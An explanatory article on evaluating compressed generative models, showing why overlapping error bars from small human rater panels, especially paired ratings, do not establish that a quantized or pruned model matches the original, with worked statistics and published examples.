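# Overlapping Error Bars from Small Rater Panels as Evidence That a Compressed Model Matches the Original

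## The claim, the panel and the error bars

Model compression means making a trained machine-learning model smaller, or reducing the computation it needs, while changing its behaviour as little as possible. Developers who compress generative models, which produce text, speech, images or video, often use a small human test to check whether the compressed model is still good enough. A few people rate outputs from both models, and the developer plots the two average ratings with an error bar around each. If the bars overlap, the developer often reports that the compressed model matches the original. How well the overlap supports that claim depends on what the bars measure and what "matches" means.

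### Why developers compress models, and how

A generative model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a machine must hold them in memory to run the model. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) reports that edge devices, the phones and small computers that run models without a data centre, often have less than 8 GB of memory. It lists quantization, pruning and distillation as the most common remedies.

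Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest scheme. The scheme divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits, to get a step size. It then stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so if the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2. When the model runs, it multiplies the 2 by the step and uses 0.2 instead of 0.234. This rounding introduces errors, but the weights take up just over a quarter of the memory they need at 16 bits.

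Developers can round a model this way after training (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it (quantization-aware training). Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that developers can combine quantization, pruning and distillation, and that the order matters.

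Developers usually make claims about quality when they release a compressed model. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, a June 2026 announcement of models with quantization-aware training, describes a mobile format that reduces one of them to 1 GB "while preserving the capabilities and quality you expect". Such claims need checking because the number of bits is a poor guide to how much quality a model loses. Park, Kim and Park (2026), in *Same Bit Width, Different Outcomes*, applied the same 4-bit rounding to several text-to-speech systems. On a five-point naturalness scale, Supertonic lost 2.8 points and Kokoro lost 0.07.

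### Why people rate the results

Park and colleagues got those scores from a program that predicts what listeners would say, which takes few resources and lets researchers test many versions. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to label such scores as predictions, because no listener gave them. They also want papers on speech synthesis to include evaluations by human listeners unless there is a good reason not to, because humans will use the product.

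The same issue arises with text. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), on compressing a translation model, asks what developers can remove "without a user noticing", and relies on human rankings when the automatic metrics disagree. Automatic metrics and human judgments can differ widely. Marchisio and colleagues quantized a language model with 103 billion parameters to 4 bits and found an average drop of 1.7% in Japanese on automatic tests, while human evaluators working with realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0%. For French the figures were 0.3% and 16.6%. These models date from 2024, and the size of the loss may differ in newer ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) compares the result with a study that used only automatic benchmarks and found no significant effect across languages. Its explanation is that larger models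 lose less at 4 bits and that automatic metrics understate the harm.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while 46% of the 2025 papers used a language model as judge. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's judgments against human ones. Human ratings therefore remain the standard for checking other measures, but they take time and money to collect, which is one reason panels stay small (here, roughly three to fifteen people).

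### Scores and choices

Most panels do one of two things: they give each output a score, or they choose between two outputs.

The best-known score is the mean opinion score, or MOS, the plain average of ratings from 1 to 5. It comes from telephony, where the International Telecommunication Union standardised listening tests for phone lines in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which is still in force. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic speech in Pashto, follows that standard and labels the points bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. Its protocol also requires authors to label any MOS table from fewer than 16 raters as preliminary. MOS is the most common rating in speech synthesis, according to *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025).

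A MOS means little by itself, and ITU (2016) issued a separate recommendation on the minimum information that must accompany one. For speech, Cooper and colleagues list the number of listeners, the samples per system, the ratings per sample, the statistical test, the question put to listeners and the scale. They add that MOS values from separate tests are not meaningfully comparable, so the same panel has to rate both the compressed model and the original.

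In a forced choice, the rater sees two outputs and must pick one. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), on image generation, describes a clean version with 200 prompts, three independent judgments on each pair of images, random order and no ties. The result is a percentage of wins. Other studies let raters decline to choose. In *Training-free Diffusion Acceleration with Bottleneck Sampling* (2025), which is about running a model faster, not compressing it, five annotators picked Model 1, Model 2 or Same. Most picked Same, and the paper calls the outputs "perceptually comparable".

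The comparative scale falls between scoring and choosing. A listener rates one sample against another from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Minixhofer and colleagues report that pairwise tests of this sort are becoming more common because they can reach significant results with fewer listeners. A study can also ask raters to both score and choose. Marchisio and colleagues showed annotators two shuffled answers to each prompt, one from the original model and one from a quantized version. The annotators scored each answer on a five-point scale, then stated a weak preference, a strong preference or a tie.

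In the *FP4DiT* (2025) study, fifteen participants looked at images from 75 prompts and picked the best of three, each produced by a different method of quantizing the same image model. At the milder of two settings, the paper's own method won 56.58% of the votes. The original model was not among the options, so the vote ranks the compression methods but cannot show whether any of them matches the original.

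### What an error bar can show

Suppose five raters score outputs from an original model and its compressed version on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows each rater's average score for each model. The numbers are invented.

| Rater | Original | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| D | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| E | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely the individual scores spread around their mean. With n scores x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄,

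SD = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

For the original model, the deviations from 4.0 are 0.4, −0.4, 0, −0.8 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 1.6. Dividing by 4 gives 0.4, and the square root of that is the SD, 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.62 for the compressed model. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would not make the SD systematically smaller, because they would disagree as much as the current raters do.

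The standard error (SE) concerns the mean instead. It estimates how much the average would move if the developer repeated the study with a new sample of the same size:

SE = SD / √n

The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation (SD) divided by √n, which here is 0.63 / √5, or 0.28, for both models. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, writes that the SD reflects the dispersion of the data and the SE reflects the precision of the mean. The formula assumes that the n observations are independent.

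A 95% confidence interval (CI) turns the SE into a range:

CI = x̄ ± t × SE

The multiplier t depends on n: it is close to 2 for large samples, 2.78 for five observations and 4.30 for three. It is larger for small samples because having few scores also makes the estimate of the SD less precise. The "95%" means that if many developers ran the same study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

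On a plot all three look alike, a line up and a line down from the mean, yet for the same ten numbers they cover quite different ranges:

| Bar | Original | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± SD | 3.37 to 4.63 | 3.08 to 4.32 |
| Mean ± SE | 3.72 to 4.28 | 3.42 to 3.98 |
| 95% CI | 3.21 to 4.79 | 2.93 to 4.47 |

With a hundred raters and the same spread, the original's SD bar would still reach 0.63 either side of the mean, while the SE bar would reach only 0.06 and the CI 0.13. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* explains that mean ± SE is itself a confidence interval, with a level of 68% in large samples but only 58% when n is 3. For five raters, the level works out to about 63%.

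A reader who does not know which bar the author drew can therefore misjudge the plot badly. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a checklist that asks authors to state whether a bar is the standard deviation or the standard error, and to explain how they calculated it. Readers cannot be relied on to work out what an unlabelled bar shows. When *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* asked students about bars on a graph, 27% mentioned the standard deviation, 6% the standard error and 2% confidence intervals.

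### From overlap to replacement

On a plot, the original's mean is a dot at 4.0 and the compressed model's is a dot at 3.7. With 95% intervals, each bar extends well past the other model's dot. With SE bars, neither bar reaches the other dot, but the bars still overlap between 3.72 and 3.98. Because the bars overlap whichever of the three kinds the developer plots, a reader may be tempted to conclude that the panel found no difference and that the compressed model is as good as the original.

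Published papers contain similar conclusions. In *Post-Training Quantization for Audio Diffusion Transformers*, Khandelwal and Fuentes (2025) compare an audio model with quantized versions of it, using automatic metrics and people's ratings from 1 to 5, and conclude that low-precision models of this type "can retain high-fidelity generation". Claims about compressed language models are worded similarly, but the evidence is usually benchmark accuracy rather than a panel's ratings. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) notes that developers often release compressed models with a phrase such as "negligible degradation", and argues that such a phrase is a claim of equivalence whether or not anyone tested for it.

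Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. The error bars of the two models overlap.
2. So the study found no difference between them.
3. So the two models are equally good on average.
4. So the compressed model can replace the original.

Each step needs its own support. Overlap is visible on a plot, though it depends on the kind of bar. Moving from overlap to "no difference found" requires a rule for judging the difference between the means from two separate bars. The rule has to suit the design, and here the same five people scored both models, so their scores come in pairs. To conclude that the models are "equally good on average", the study must also have been capable of detecting a difference large enough to matter, and somebody must have said how large that is, preferably before seeing the data. Replacement is a practical decision about users, so it requires that the raters and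 prompts resemble the people and tasks the model will serve, and that the average reflects what those people care about.

### A published listening test

*BitTTS* (Kawamura, Hasumi and colleagues, 2025) compresses a text-to-speech system for use on small devices. The system consists of an acoustic model, which turns text into a description of the sound, and a vocoder, which turns that description into a waveform. The original system stores its weights at 32 bits and takes up 25.66 MB.

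The researchers used quantization-aware training at 4 bits, which allows each weight 16 values, and at 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which allows only −1, 0 and 1. Because hardware usually stores numbers in units of 8 bits, they also packed the three-valued weights in groups of five, whose 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations fit into the 256 values of an 8-bit number. At each level they quantized the acoustic model alone, the vocoder alone, and both. They also trained a small 32-bit model with fewer channels, as an example of shrinking a system without quantization.

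Fifteen raters then judged the naturalness of 30 utterances on the five-point scale. The table gives the MOS with 95% confidence intervals. The 1.58-bit sizes include the packing.

| Version | Part quantized | Size (MB) | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | – | 4.24 ± 0.09 |
| Original, 32-bit | none | 25.66 | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Small 32-bit model | none | 12.78 | 1.20 ± 0.04 |
| 4-bit | acoustic model | 11.40 | 3.34 ± 0.10 |
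| 4-bit | vocoder | 23.12 | 2.57 ± 0.10 |
| 4-bit | both | 8.87 | 2.96 ± 0.11 |
| 1.58-bit | acoustic model | 7.60 | 3.30 ± 0.10 |
| 1.58-bit | vocoder | 22.45 | 3.18 ± 0.11 |
| 1.58-bit | both | 4.39 | 3.09 ± 0.11 |

The intervals are far narrower than those of the five invented raters. If all fifteen people scored all 30 utterances, each mean rests on 450 ratings, and the formula gives about ±0.09 for 450 independent ratings with an SD of one point. This suggests n is the number of ratings, not people, although Kawamura and colleagues do not explain how they computed the intervals. MOS values from different tests are not directly comparable, since even the score for real recordings varies. Real speech averaged 3.70 in the listening tests of Minixhofer and colleagues, which used different listeners and material.

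Every quantized version scored lower than the original. The best fell by 0.41 points, and its interval, 3.24 to 3.44, lies wholly below the original's, 3.66 to 3.84. The authors write that quantization makes small models "without significantly degrading quality", but they are comparing the quantized versions with the small 32-bit model, which scored only 1.20. They report that quantizing only the vocoder to 4 bits reduced the file size by about a tenth and lowered the score by 1.18 points, possibly, they suggest, because the vocoder's training became unstable. Quantizing only the acoustic model to 1.58 bits reduced the file size by 70% and lowered the score by 0.45 points, and they recommend leaving the vocoder unquantized. That advice may not apply to other systems. Park and colleagues also found the vocoder to be the weak component of Supertonic, but in two other systems it was a different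 component, and they had predicted the wrong one for both.

The error bars do overlap elsewhere in the table, between the two levels of compression. With only the acoustic model quantized, the 4-bit version has an interval of 3.24 to 3.44 and the 1.58-bit version has one of 3.20 to 3.40. Kawamura and colleagues describe the 1.58-bit models as "comparable or even higher" in MOS. With only the vocoder quantized, the 1.58-bit version is clearly higher, at 3.18 against 2.57 for the 4-bit version. For the acoustic model, "comparable" rests on two means and their overlapping intervals, with no test of the difference between the means.

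## Why overlapping bars do not show that two models score the same

The first step of the inference is to conclude from overlapping bars that the study found no difference. Statisticians normally decide this with a significance test, which yields a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true means were equal. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Checking whether two bars overlap often gives a different answer from this test, and the answer can be badly wrong when the same people rate both models.

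### Where the bars separate

Suppose a large group of people rates the original model and a different large group rates the compressed one, so the two mean ratings are independent. Suppose also that both means have the same standard error, SE. Each 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 SE on either side of its mean, so the intervals stop overlapping once the means are 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 SE apart.

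The significance test compares the difference with the standard error of the difference. For independent means the squares of the standard errors add, so

SE of the difference = √(SE² + SE²) = 1.41 SE

and the difference is significant from 1.96 × 1.41 SE = 2.77 SE. This threshold is lower because chance seldom pushes one mean far up and the other far down in the same study. The overlap check in effect demands a gap wide enough to cover that unlikely case.

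When two means differ by between 2.77 and 3.92 SE, their bars overlap even though the difference is significant. Suppose the original averages 4.00 and the compressed model 3.84, each with an SE of 0.05. Their intervals, 3.90 to 4.10 and 3.74 to 3.94, overlap, but the difference of 0.16 is 3.2 SE and p is 0.02. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.30 points in the original's favor.

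Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, give a real example from a survey about bicycle helmets in Texas schools. About 67% of the younger pupils and 42% of the older ones agreed that students must wear helmets. The two confidence intervals overlapped slightly, but the difference was significant (p = 0.0099). They also calculated that, with shares of 65% and 40%, the intervals overlap and the difference is significant for every group size from 30 to 57. A developer who asks two separate groups whether a model's outputs are acceptable could easily have groups of that size.

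Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap check with the standard test. Whenever the intervals are separate, the standard test also finds a difference, but it can still find one when they overlap, so the overlap check misses more real differences. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using the overlap check for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method.

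*Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) restates and extends the formulas from which the size of the loss can be calculated. When the true means are equal, a test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference in 5% of studies, while the overlap check does so in only 0.56%. The overlap check also misses more real differences. If the standard test would detect a difference 80% of the time, the bars will be separate only about 51% of the time. The mismatch is largest when the two standard errors are equal, and it shrinks slowly as they diverge. An original and its compressed version, rated on the same scale by groups of the same size, will usually have nearly equal standard errors.

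### How much overlap is too much

The amount of overlap is more informative than its mere presence. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, measures it in "arms", an arm being the distance from the mean to one end of the interval. For two independent means with 95% intervals, he gives these approximate values:

| Position of the intervals | p |
|---|---|
| Overlap by one whole arm | 0.2 |
| Overlap by half an arm | 0.05 |
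| Ends just touch | 0.01 |
| Gap of half an arm | 0.001 |

The values are slightly conservative. For large groups with equal standard errors, p is 0.05 when the bars overlap by 0.59 of an arm and 0.006 when their ends touch.

Cumming restricts the rule to groups of at least ten whose intervals differ in width by no more than a factor of two. Many rater panels are smaller, which makes the plain overlap check even more misleading. With five raters per model, each arm of the interval is 2.78 SE long, so the bars overlap until the means are 5.55 SE apart. The standard t test estimates the spread from all ten scores together, so its multiplier is smaller, and the difference is significant once the means are 3.26 SE apart. The bars can therefore overlap by about 0.8 of an arm while p is below 0.05. With three raters per model, a difference can be significant even when each mean lies inside the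 other model's interval.

### Standard-error and standard-deviation bars

A gap between bars that show one standard error (SE) either side of the mean does not establish a difference. The bars separate when the means are 2 SE apart, but the difference must reach 2.77 SE to be significant at the 0.05 level. Cumming puts p at 0.16 for large, equal groups whose SE bars just touch. If SE bars overlap and the groups are independent and of similar size, p is above 0.05 and the difference is not significant, as the software company GraphPad explains in its help page *What you can conclude when two error bars overlap (or don't)?*

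Standard-deviation bars cannot be read this way, because their length does not depend on the number of raters, whereas the significance of a difference depends heavily on it. Suppose that separate groups of raters had produced the running example's means of 4.0 and 3.7, with SDs of 0.63 and 0.62. In the table, t is the difference between the means divided by its standard error.

| Raters per model | SE of the difference | t | p |
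|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 2.39 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 7.57 | below 0.000000000001 |

The SD bars are identical in all three rows and overlap across most of their length. They would separate only if the models differed by more than 1.25 points, no matter how many people took part.

### When the same people rate both models

All of this assumes that the two means are independent. But in the running example, the same five people scored both models, which changes the result far more than the choice of error bar does.

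Rater E is generous and gave both models high marks, while rater D is strict and gave both low ones. Most of the spread within each model's scores comes from such differences between people. They make each bar long, but they say little about which model is better, because each rater's generosity or strictness applies to both models. Subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other removes it. In general,

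Var(difference) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the scores of the two models, Var is the variance (the square of the SD), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when raters who score one model high also tend to score the other high. If the scores are independent, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the sum used above. The five raters' scores have variances of 0.400 and 0.385 and a covariance of 0.390, so the variance of the difference is 0.400 + 0.385 − 0.780 = 0.005.

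The paired differences are −0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.3 and its standard error is √(0.005/5) = 0.032, so t is about −9.5 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.21. Every rater scored the original higher. An unpaired test on the same ten scores doesn't match them by rater and gives a t of about −0.76, which is far from significant. Like the unpaired test, the two 95% bars would make the models look almost indistinguishable to a reader.

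Readers cannot tell from the separate bars which situation a study is in. If the ten scores stayed the same but the rater who scored the original highest gave the compressed model its lowest score, and so on in reverse order, both means and their error bars would be unchanged.

| | Scores as given | Same scores, rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, raters A to E | −0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3 | −1.0, 0.5, −0.4, 1.3, −1.9 |
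| Mean difference | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| SE of the mean difference | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| t | −9.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% CI | −0.39 to −0.21 | −1.85 to 1.25 |

In the rearranged version, the raters disagree about which model is better, and the average is very uncertain. Cumming and Finch also explain in *Inference by Eye* that, depending on the correlation between the two sets of scores, each arm of the interval for a paired difference can be almost zero or as long as the two separate arms combined. They therefore offer no overlap rule for paired data and call the separate intervals "irrelevant" to the difference. They advise plotting the mean of the differences with its own interval and checking whether that interval includes zero.

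Real raters are rarely as consistent as these invented ones, and the large t depends on the differences being so similar in size. A test that counted only the direction of each difference would give p = 0.06, since five fair coins all land the same way once in sixteen tries. But some positive correlation between the two models' scores is likely whenever the same people judge both. It is also likely when both models respond to the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others for any model. In either case, error bars drawn separately for each model will usually overstate the uncertainty about the difference.

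In the speech-synthesis test by Kawamura and colleagues, the 4-bit and 1.58-bit acoustic models scored 3.34 and 3.30, with overlapping intervals. If the same listeners rated both models, the intervals can't show whether the 0.04-point gap came from a small but consistent preference or from large disagreements that mostly cancelled out.

### How researchers read the bars

Researchers commonly misread error bars. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to a website that showed two means with error bars. Participants had to adjust the figure until they judged the two means to be just significantly different at p < 0.05. The 473 responses suggested that many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from SE bars.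 Many also did not appreciate that it matters whether the two means are independent or come from repeated measurements of the same people. Cumming and Finch, describing this research, report that a large majority tended to overlook statements that the measurements were repeated. A reader who overlooked this in the running example would assume the ratings came from two separate panels and miss the difference between the models.

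The mistake has also appeared in many published papers. Cumming reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 health-science articles that equated significance with non-overlapping intervals. A guide for ecologists, *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still lists the idea that overlapping intervals mean a non-significant difference as a false interpretation. Students have trouble even before they interpret the bars. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful noticed that the graph they were shown did not specify which kind of bar it used.

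### A published case from 2026

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) go further and treat overlap as evidence of a match. Their Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared doctors' written advice with that of five language models. Its human ratings and wording resemble those of many model comparisons, although it did not study compression.

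Kenyan nurses wrote short clinical cases, and the researchers drew a sample of 507 across twelve areas of care. Doctors from a group of 51, most with less than a year's experience, wrote answers by hand. GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3 answered the same cases in mid-2025. Six experienced family physicians scored the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written each one. They used a five-point scale in eleven domains, such as agreement with guidelines, omission of critical information and avoidance of demographic bias. When a pair differed by one point, the lower score stood, and they met to resolve larger gaps. Agreement within pairs was mostly slight to moderate, with weighted kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

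The researchers fitted a Bayesian regression to estimate the probability of a score of 4 or 5 for each source and domain. Each estimate had a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. For omission of critical information, the doctors' answers had an estimated 11% chance of a high score, while the answers from all five language models had a chance above 90%. This gap is good evidence that the physicians rated the two kinds of answer differently.

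The problem is in the domains without a gap. Mwaniki and colleagues write that the doctors "matched the LLMs" on demographic and socioeconomic bias, "as indicated by overlapping credible intervals", and they describe the five language models as similar to one another for the same reason. Overlapping intervals are compatible with both equal and unequal performance, and the researchers do not say how small a difference would have to be to count as a match. On demographic bias, the doctors averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the language models 4.91 to 4.94. The researchers note that scores this close to the top of the scale leave little room for any difference to appear.

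Every source answered the same cases, so the comparison could also have paired the scores by case. The paper describes a regression that allows for some panels being stricter than others, but mentions no similar allowance for some cases being harder than others. This matters most for the comparison among the language models, where o3 had the highest average in most domains, because separate intervals can overlap even when one model has a small, consistent lead on the same cases.

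Mwaniki and colleagues also estimated the differences between pairs of sources directly, which avoids the overlap problem. But even an interval for the difference that includes zero only means that we can't tell from the data which source is better.

### What can be said for overlap

If two 95% intervals from independent samples do not overlap, the difference is significant, because the sum of two standard errors is always larger than the standard error of the difference. The same is true of paired scores, since even a perfect negative correlation cannot make the standard error of the difference exceed that sum. In the test by Kawamura and colleagues, the original's interval lies entirely above every quantized version's, so a reader can conclude that the listeners rated the original higher, provided the intervals are sound.

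GraphPad's example of two samples with separate intervals but no significant difference relies on a t test that assumes both groups have the same spread. One sample has 10 values with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the other has 100 values with a mean of 3 and an SD of 10, so the assumption is plainly false. GraphPad reports p = 0.35, but Welch's t test, which doesn't assume equal spread, gives p of about 0.005.

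One could also defend using overlap by redrawing the bars so that overlap matches the significance test. If the difference between two independent means becomes significant at 2.77 SE, then bars with arms half that long, 1.39 SE, will just touch at p = 0.05. These bars are 83.4% confidence intervals. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports simulations in which samples from populations with the same mean had overlapping 84% intervals about 95% of the time, as a test at the 5% level requires. The usual 95% intervals overlapped more than 99% of the time.

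Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, traces the idea to the statistician John Tukey and calls the redrawn bars comparative confidence intervals. He recommends them mainly for plots with several groups, where a reader wants to see at a glance which differ. A plot comparing an original model with six quantized versions is one example. He bases the bars' length on a test that corrects for the number of comparisons. The bars are less useful with only two models, because one interval for the difference gives the same information.

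The method also works for paired scores if the bars are calculated from the paired differences. In the running example, the difference becomes significant at 0.088 points, so each arm would be 0.044 long. The bars would run from 3.96 to 4.04 for the original and from 3.66 to 3.74 for the compressed model, with a wide gap between them. But they would no longer show how precisely the panel had measured either model's average. Cumming's main objection is that readers will take any such bar for an ordinary 95% interval, regardless of the caption.

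Even correctly drawn comparative intervals cannot show that two models are equal, because they only reproduce a significance test. When they overlap, p is above 0.05, so the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, along with many other values. If ten different people had given the ten scores in the running example, five for each model, the comparative bars would overlap. But the interval for the difference would run from −1.21 to 0.61, so the data would still be compatible with a compressed model more than a full point worse on a five-point scale.

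Cumming describes a scheme by the psychologist Warren Tryon that uses adjusted intervals to classify results as different, equivalent, or indeterminate, meaning that the data establish neither difference nor equivalence. Overlap alone rules out only "different." Cumming and Finch treat two means as equal for practical purposes only if the interval for their difference is narrow and contains only values too small to matter.

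Fewer raters or noisier ratings also make the bars longer and so more likely to overlap. A developer who counts overlap as a match is therefore more likely to find one by running a worse study.

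## Why failing to find a difference is weak evidence with few raters

Suppose the developer ignores the separate error bars, runs a t test on the paired differences, and gets a non-significant result. This is the right test for the design, so the developer can fairly say that the study found no difference. The result supports the further conclusion that the two models are equally good on average only to the extent that the panel was likely to detect a loss if there was one. With five raters, the chance of detecting it is often small.

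### Two kinds of error

A significance test can indicate a difference when the true means are equal (a type 1 error, or false positive) or miss a difference that exists (a type 2 error, or false negative). The researcher sets the probability of a type 1 error directly, usually at 5%. The probability of a type 2 error depends on the size of the true difference, the spread of the scores and the number of observations. Power is 1 minus the probability of a type 2 error, which is the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size (Christensen, 2007, *Methodology of superiority vs. equivalence trials and non-inferiority trials*).

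In the running example, the paired differences had an SD of only 0.07 because the invented raters agreed almost perfectly about how much worse the compressed model was. Suppose instead that the compressed model truly loses 0.3 points on average, but raters disagree more about how much worse it is, so the differences have an SD of 0.5. With five raters, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.5 / √5 = 0.22, and the mean difference must be at least 2.78 standard errors to be significant. If the sample SD is also 0.5, that threshold is 0.62 points, about twice the true loss.

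The exact power comes from the noncentral t distribution, which describes how t varies from one study to the next when the true difference is not zero. It depends on n − 1 and on the true difference measured in standard errors:

λ = 0.3 / (0.5 / √n)

With five raters, λ is 1.34 and the power, the probability that t falls beyond ±2.78, is 18%. With 25 raters, λ is 3.0, the threshold falls to ±2.06, and the power is 82%. With only five raters, power reaches 80% only when the true loss is about 0.84 points. These figures count each rater as one independent observation, so extra ratings from the same five people do not increase the sample size.

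### What a null result is worth

Power also determines how much a non-significant result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the developer starts with even odds between two possibilities, no loss at all and a loss of 0.3 points. If there is no loss, the test comes out non-significant 95% of the time. If there is a loss, five raters still produce a non-significant result 82% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no loss after such a result is

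0.95 / (0.95 + 0.82) = 0.54

The study has moved the developer from 50% to 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

| Raters | Power to detect a loss of 0.3 | Chance of a non-significant result if there is a loss | Probability of no loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 61% |
| 15 | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| 25 | 82% | 18% | 84% |

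Even 25 raters are enough only to detect losses of about this size or larger. If the true loss were 0.1 points, they would find a significant difference only 16% of the time, so a non-significant result raises the probability that the compressed model matches the original from 50% to just 53%.

The calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, but the observed difference is more informative. If five raters' differences average exactly zero, that outcome is 0.41 times as probable under a loss of 0.3 as under no loss, which raises the probability of no loss from 50% to 71%. With 25 raters, the same outcome would raise it to 99%. A non-significant result can also be evidence of a loss. If five raters give the compressed model 0.3 points less on average, with an SD of 0.5, p is 0.25. The developer may report "no significant difference", although this result is more than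 twice as probable under a loss of 0.3 as under no loss.

### Null results in medicine

The same problem arises in clinical trials. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. A test at the 5% level has the same chance when there is no difference, so a null result was about equally likely either way and was not evidence for or against the difference.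 The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The other example shows that repeated null results can hide a real effect. Researchers combined 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, and found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had been statistically significant individually, and Altman and Bland blame this for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of streptokinase.

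The same thing can happen with rater panels. If five separate groups of five raters test the compressed model that truly loses 0.3 points, all five groups will find no significant difference 37% of the time. A developer could easily take five null results as strong evidence that the compressed model matches the original, yet a single test on all 25 raters would detect the loss 82% of the time.

### Power calculated after the study

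A developer who is told that the panel was too small may respond by calculating the test's "observed power", which is its power if the observed difference and SD are taken as the true values. The developer may then argue that if the test was not significant but its observed power was high, there is probably no difference.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommend a power calculation after the data are in to help interpret non-significant results. They show that observed power cannot help with this, because for any given test it is completely determined by the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. For the five raters who found a loss of 0.3 points with p = 0.25, observed power is 18%. A standard test of this kind therefore cannot produce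 the hoped-for combination of a clearly non-significant result and high observed power.

A subtler version uses the observed SD but not the observed difference. The developer calculates how large a loss the panel would have had, say, an 80% chance of detecting, and treats that as an upper limit on the true loss. Hoenig and Heisey show that this leads to a paradox. In an invented example, two panels of five raters both find an average loss of 0.3 points.

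| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the paired differences | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| p | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loss detectable with 80% power | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 95% CI for the difference | −0.92 to 0.32 | −0.67 to 0.07 |

Panel 2 gives better evidence of a loss than Panel 1 does, because its p-value is smaller and its interval lies almost entirely on the side of a loss. Yet under the power argument, Panel 2 would be the stronger evidence that the models are equal, because neither result is significant and Panel 2 could have detected a smaller loss.

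The supposed upper limit can also be too low. In Hoenig and Heisey's example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is just short of significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had 97% power against a true value of 4, so the power argument would dismiss 4 as too large, although it lies inside the interval. Hoenig and Heisey recommend looking at the interval and argue that, once a researcher has it, power calculations add nothing to the interpretation.

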